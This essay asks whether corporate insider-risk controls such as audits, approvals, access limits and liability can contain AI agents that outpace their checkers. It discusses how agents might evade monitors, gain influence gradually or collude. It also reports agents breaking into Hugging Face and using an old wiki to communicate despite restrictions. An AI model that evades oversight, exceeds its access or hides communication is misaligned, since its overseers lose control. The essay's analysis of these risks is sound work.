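Companies already have procedures for powerful insiders who might cause harm. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), proposes applying them to AI models by giving each model an identity, limiting its privileges, logging its activity and setting boundaries to contain it. He doesn't assume that the models are malicious, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He sets aside the hard problem of alignment and wants companies to start with containment.

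Nadella is recommending a design. The common reassurance about AI agents goes further and predicts how well such a design will work:

1. Some employees cheat, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones.
2. Organizations nevertheless keep the damage tolerable.
3. They do so largely with controls such as approvals, audits, divided duties and restricted access.
4. Organizations can apply the same controls to AI agents.
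5. So the damage from AI agents will stay tolerable too.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is probably right too, although collections of fraud cases omit fraud that nobody noticed. Parity matters to the fourth because "the same controls" is ambiguous. If it means the same procedures, the premise is true, since a company could require a second signature on an agent's invoices tomorrow. But the conclusion follows only if those procedures also stop about as much bad work as before. When checkers have to rely on their own knowledge, that depends on how much more capable the worker is.

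The third premise leaves out part of how controls work. An audit that examines a tenth of all transactions is a poor way to find stolen money, but it may be enough to discourage people from stealing. In the simplest account, it deters an employee who cares only about money when:

chance of detection × cost of punishment > gain from cheating

Suppose a clerk could steal $5,000, and that losing their job and reputation would cost them $100,000. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected punishment is $10,000, which is more than the clerk would gain. If the clerk learns to hide the theft well enough to cut that chance to 4%, the expected punishment falls to $4,000 and stealing becomes profitable. Real clerks also have consciences, so the change would be less abrupt. Still, a moderate drop in the chance of detection can remove most of a control's effect, and a company couldn't foresee this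 from its past losses.

### Hanson's reply to Christiano

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people might lose control of AI gradually, without a surprise attack by a malicious machine. AI systems would become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police, and those goals would drift away from what people want. Advisers might manipulate investors into thinking they have had an impact. Systems that seek influence for its own sake might also spread, until society could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation.

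The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year, in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, that this fear doesn't fit what economists have learned about agents. When a principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn an *agency rent*, which is pay beyond what it would need. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents, and the principal's other losses from imperfect delegation, grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so that if agents do twice as much, the principal both gains and loses about twice as much.

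He took Christiano to be predicting that losses would grow so much faster than gains that people would end up worse off, which would be a drastic change. Suppose an owner's agents produce $100,000 of value and the owner loses a tenth of it, keeping $90,000. If more capable agents produce $1 million, the owner is still better off unless he loses more than 91% of it.

Hanson knew of nothing in the research that supported such a change. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, but greater intelligence in the agent, all else equal, isn't one of them. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, which he treats as infinitely smart, and typically yield modest rents. He also asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage the kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler servants, and suspects the opposite.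 He thinks anyone who claims that AI agents are radically different should have to argue for it.

This is a good reply to the idea that ability alone makes delegation ruinous. But the loss in the 91% calculation can't exceed the value of the agent's work, and a real agent can do more damage than its work is worth, as Knight Capital's order program did. Hanson also qualifies his claim with "all else equal," which is seldom the case. He says delegation is harder when an agent's knowledge and actions are hidden from the principal and from other agents, and an agent that understands the work better than anyone else will usually have more hidden knowledge.

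Hanson added that even if agency problems were severe, that wouldn't justify trying to solve them long before anyone knew the details of powerful AI. Waiting may have been reasonable in 2019, but companies now use the agents he was talking about.

### What the models leave out

A model with a perfectly rational agent can still produce modest rents. In an example from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), an employer hires a gold miner but can't see whether the miner works hard. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of a $2,000 find and a one-third chance of a $500 find. Slacking reverses the odds. With no bonus, the miner slacks and the employer makes $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for each large find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and the employer's average rises to $1,433.

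If the miner cares only about average income, the effort must cost them the equivalent of about $33, because working hard raises the chance of the bonus by a third. They collect about $67 on average, so half pays for the effort and half is an agency rent. The employer doesn't have to know anything about mining. A cleverer miner would behave the same way, because the miner has only two choices in the model.

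Now suppose a clever miner discovers a third choice, which is to mix fool's gold into a small find so that it passes for a large one. The miner can slack and collect the bonus every time. The employer's average falls to $900, less than with no bonus at all. Assaying every find would solve the problem, but an employer who has never heard of fool's gold may not think to do it.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made this criticism in general terms in 2020, after asking several economists what could be learned about AI from research on agency. They wrote that the vast majority of models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. People who worry about AI accidents fear that an agent will do something its designers hadn't thought of, and a model that rules this out can't be used to estimate how likely it is. A few models do allow the principal to be unaware of some actions, but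 Carlier and Davidson doubted that much could be learned from them, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, as it does with the fool's gold.

Carlier and Davidson also looked for models with a less capable principal, and found only two papers in which the principal was more *boundedly rational* than the agent, meaning more limited in its ability to reason. Economists who study unequal ability usually study the reverse case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. So Hanson was right that the research hadn't found smarter agents more troublesome, but hardly anyone seems to have studied agents smarter than their principals, which is the case that matters for parity. Carlier and Davidson said they had searched extensively but didn't describe how, so their count is only a rough guide to the state of research in 2020.

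Their third complaint was that the results are brittle. A small change in the assumptions can change the best contract completely, so a finding about one kind of agent may not carry over to another. They concluded that the research offers little evidence either way about how large AI agents' rents would be.

Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic and recommend the theory for systems in which AI agents delegate to one another. But they warn that the obvious remedy, having a supervisor monitor the others' work, assumes that the supervisor can verify it with little effort. In their mining example, the employer still knows both of the miner's choices.

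Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson in the comments. He denied having said that the research was strong evidence against Christiano, and repeated that his point was about who should have to make the argument. He wrote that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory, so the complaint proves little. He added that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if leaving it out had missed a large share of real agency problems. He thought critics should either explain why AI is different or build the missing models. He didn't mind if the conclusions followed quickly, since supply and demand is a simple model too.

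Hanson's best point is about real principals. Most business owners couldn't list the ways a bookkeeper might rob them, yet most aren't ruined. But auditors and other bookkeepers could list them. Ordinary experience shows that people can manage when they personally know less than their agents, but it is much weaker evidence about cases where no third party knows more than they do.

### Ordinary rents and deposed kings

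Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large agency rents. He said it didn't, because AI systems could gain influence through rents of ordinary size, and the main loss would come later, from what they did with that influence. Carlier and Davidson compared this to a worker who buys a gun with their wages and later shoots their employer. The shooting would harm the employer, but economists wouldn't count it as an agency rent. People might even grow richer for a time while their share of influence over the future shrank.

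If Christiano is right, neither Hanson's research nor the reassurance from human organizations bears directly on the worst outcomes. Organizations check whether an agent did its task properly and whether money is missing. An AI system that did every task acceptably while gaining a little influence each time could pass all those checks, even if the checkers were equally capable. So parity isn't enough to rule out Christiano's scenario. Carlier and Davidson conceded, though, that Christiano's original wording made Hanson's reading reasonable.

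Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected to the example of the child monarch. Edward V of England was a boy when his protector deposed him, became Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Armstrong argued that Hanson had looked only at economics, where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. Economic models mostly assume that courts will enforce contracts. When nobody can punish the agent, the punishment term in the deterrence formula is zero, so even the certainty of being caught doesn't deter the agent.

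A critic replied that Armstrong had picked out the failures, and that courtiers depose adult rulers too. We would need to know whether they deposed child rulers more often, and Armstrong gave no figures for that. His examples still show that Hanson's argument depends on an institution stronger than the agent. Carlier and Davidson thought this was less of a problem than Armstrong did, at least while AI systems are about as capable as people or while other AI systems help with enforcement. They added that people would soon stop using agents they couldn't hold to an agreement. That may be too hopeful, because people would have to notice the breach first, and a company that depends on its agents may find it very expensive to switch them off.

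### Control without matching the agent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical case for the reassurance, without economic models, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. A company can decide which accounts an agent may use even if it can't limit how clever the agent is.

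Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual comparison between an AI system and an unaided person. People have always used tools to extend their abilities, and the two see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using it. They consider human slowness irrelevant in most areas because few jobs need fast calculation or reactions. For jobs that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

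They don't defend requiring a person to approve every action, which is the control that depends most on parity. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer periodic audits, and monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly. They also want agents to have access only to what a task requires, circuit breakers that stop operations at a preset threshold, and actions that people can reverse. They think a system should prove reliable on less important decisions before it makes important ones.

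Several of these measures need little or no parity. An agent without the payroll password can't steal from the payroll, however well it understands accounting, unless it finds a way around the restriction. Audits and monitoring need more, because an auditor has to recognize bad work and a monitor has to know what unexpected behavior looks like. Starting with unimportant decisions will expose a clumsy system, but not one that behaves well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's inner workings, which no employer can do with an employee.

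A more recent case challenges their claim about people with tools. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a leading specialist struggled to follow it even with AI help. Software could verify the proof, but there is no equivalent check for a business plan. And although reaction speed may rarely matter, volume often does. For example, agents can submit more code than reviewers have time to read.

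In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan offered a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs, have found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders coped because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that 15-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites.

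The example supports the idea that a tool can make up for a person's limits. But when a fuzzer finds an input that crashes a program, even a much less skilled person can confirm the result by running the program on that input again. An AI reviewer's opinion that a contract is fair doesn't come with evidence that such a person could check.

The incidents of summer 2026 somewhat changed Kapoor and Narayanan's view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that known methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and they admit they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions." They also say controlling agents is not a solved problem, and that control will keep pace with capabilities only if companies invest enough in it.

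They count the early discovery of the agents' behavior in favor of their general outlook, because the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. This is some comfort, but discovery depended on the investigators being better at finding traces than the agents were at hiding them, a kind of parity that may not last. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's capabilities, and that containment depends on detection.

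Kapoor and Narayanan still think that extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is sufficient without alignment. The answer probably depends on the control. A spending limit works the same way whatever the agent's aims are, but evidence about those aims is very useful when the person approving the agent's proposals can't judge the proposals themselves, as with the factory manager and the boiler.

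In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve themselves. In September he called the human bottleneck in AI work "essential for remaining in control." He wrote that people needn't supervise every task as long as the overall process has enough points where they can step in. He thinks this could fail in a closed loop, in which AI systems build their successors without people.

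### Kolt on monitoring, rewards and penalties

In *Governing AI Agents* (*Notre Dame Law Review*, 2026), Noam Kolt doubts that the traditional ways of managing human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will carry over to AI agents.

Gaps in expertise and speed both make monitoring harder. Kolt cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a principal chooses an agent for its specialized knowledge and so can never hope to check its performance completely. Kolt also argues that monitoring capable agents will be expensive, especially when they work faster and on a larger scale than any person could. A company can also run as many copies of one trained system as it can pay for.

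Arrow's observation applies to every surgeon, yet people still have operations. Patients can get by with weak monitoring because a surgeon has a license, an income and a reputation to lose. Kolt points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison wouldn't deter them. The punishment term in the deterrence formula is again close to zero, this time because the agent doesn't mind being punished. An audit that examines a tenth of an agent's work would then stop at most about a tenth of its bad actions, even if the auditor were as capable as the agent. Training an agent to care about its own money or freedom could make matters worse, because it would then have a reason to take money or to resist being switched off.

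Some of the differences favor the checker. Kolt notes that AI agents can keep detailed records of everything they do, that developers can read many of their intermediate reasoning steps, and that researchers can experiment on them in ways they couldn't on people. He also thinks harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and an incompetent agent isn't trying to get past the check.

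Someone still has to make sense of the records. Mitchell and colleagues complain that companies tell users to audit and double-check agents' output when there are virtually no mechanisms for doing so effectively. Kolt considers AI monitors promising because they could match the speed and scale of other agents. But the monitors are open to the same failures as those agents, and if people trust them too much, one failure could do widespread damage. He adds that monitoring only identifies a problem, and something else has to stop it.

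### Can the rest of society make up the difference?

Hanson's point about real principals suggests that the principal may not need to match the agent, as long as rival experts, courts and mechanical checks together can. Shareholders, for example, rely on auditors, journalists and competitors who understand the business better than they do.

Rival experts can make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge if they know as much as the agent and have a reason to contradict it. A child monarch might be quite safe with two clever ministers who distrust each other. But one rival can remove another. Before Richard III took the throne, he arrested the uncle who had brought up the child king, Edward V. AI agents might be able to cooperate with their rivals instead. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. Even without cooperation, AI checkers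 tend to make the same errors, so a panel of them provides less protection than its size suggests.

The rivals' knowledge also has to reach someone who can act on it. Madoff had equals outside the SEC throughout his fraud, but that didn't help his investors.

Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would let courts penalize a party that certainly cares about money. This answers Kolt's worry about agents that can't be deterred, but it doesn't raise the chance of detection. Suppose an agent's hidden mistakes cost customers $1 million each, and only one in fifty is discovered. A developer that pays only for the harm in the discovered cases will pay an average of $20,000 per mistake. To make it bear the full cost, courts would have to award $50 million for each mistake discovered.

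Of the three, only mechanical checks can work without a checker as capable as the worker. Rival experts and expert witnesses still require parity, but from someone other than the principal. If that someone is an AI system, the principal has to find out whether it is reliable, and testing it with planted errors can partly show this. So the compromise is right that a company's managers don't need to understand everything its agents do, but it fails where the agents are more capable than every independent expert and the work has no mechanical check.

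Organizational controls make up for an owner's lack of expertise better than for a lack of speed. An owner can hire a specialist within a week, but tips, annual audits and lawsuits are too slow to stop an agent that does its damage in an afternoon.

### Which versions survive

People who offer the reassurance may have quite different protections in mind:

| Why the damage should stay tolerable | If the agent is more expert | If the agent is faster |
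|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach much of value | Survives, unless the agent finds a way around the limits | Survives |
| Automatic checks block harmful actions | Survives for harms that someone has specified | Survives |
| Rival experts expose bad work | Survives if they are as expert, independent and heard | Survives only if they are fast too |
| Courts make someone pay | Survives for obvious harm | Survives as compensation, but comes too late to prevent harm |
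| People review each action | Fails where they have to rely on their own judgement | Fails unless the work waits for them |
| Audits and penalties deter cheating | Fails where auditors can't recognize it | Fails if the audited share becomes too small |

The last two controls need special conditions to work despite either gap, and they are probably what most people picture when they think of how a company controls its staff. The first two work despite both gaps, so Nadella's proposal is strongest where it limits what a model can do and weaker where it relies on someone reading the logs.

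However, limits also make an agent less useful, because much valuable work requires access to valuable things. An agent that handles refunds, for example, has to be able to move money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to be constantly tempted to let AI systems carry out larger tasks from start to finish, with fewer points at which people can check them. They think the resulting risks will discourage companies from going too far. But a company that can't follow its agents' work may not notice those risks until after it has loosened the limits.
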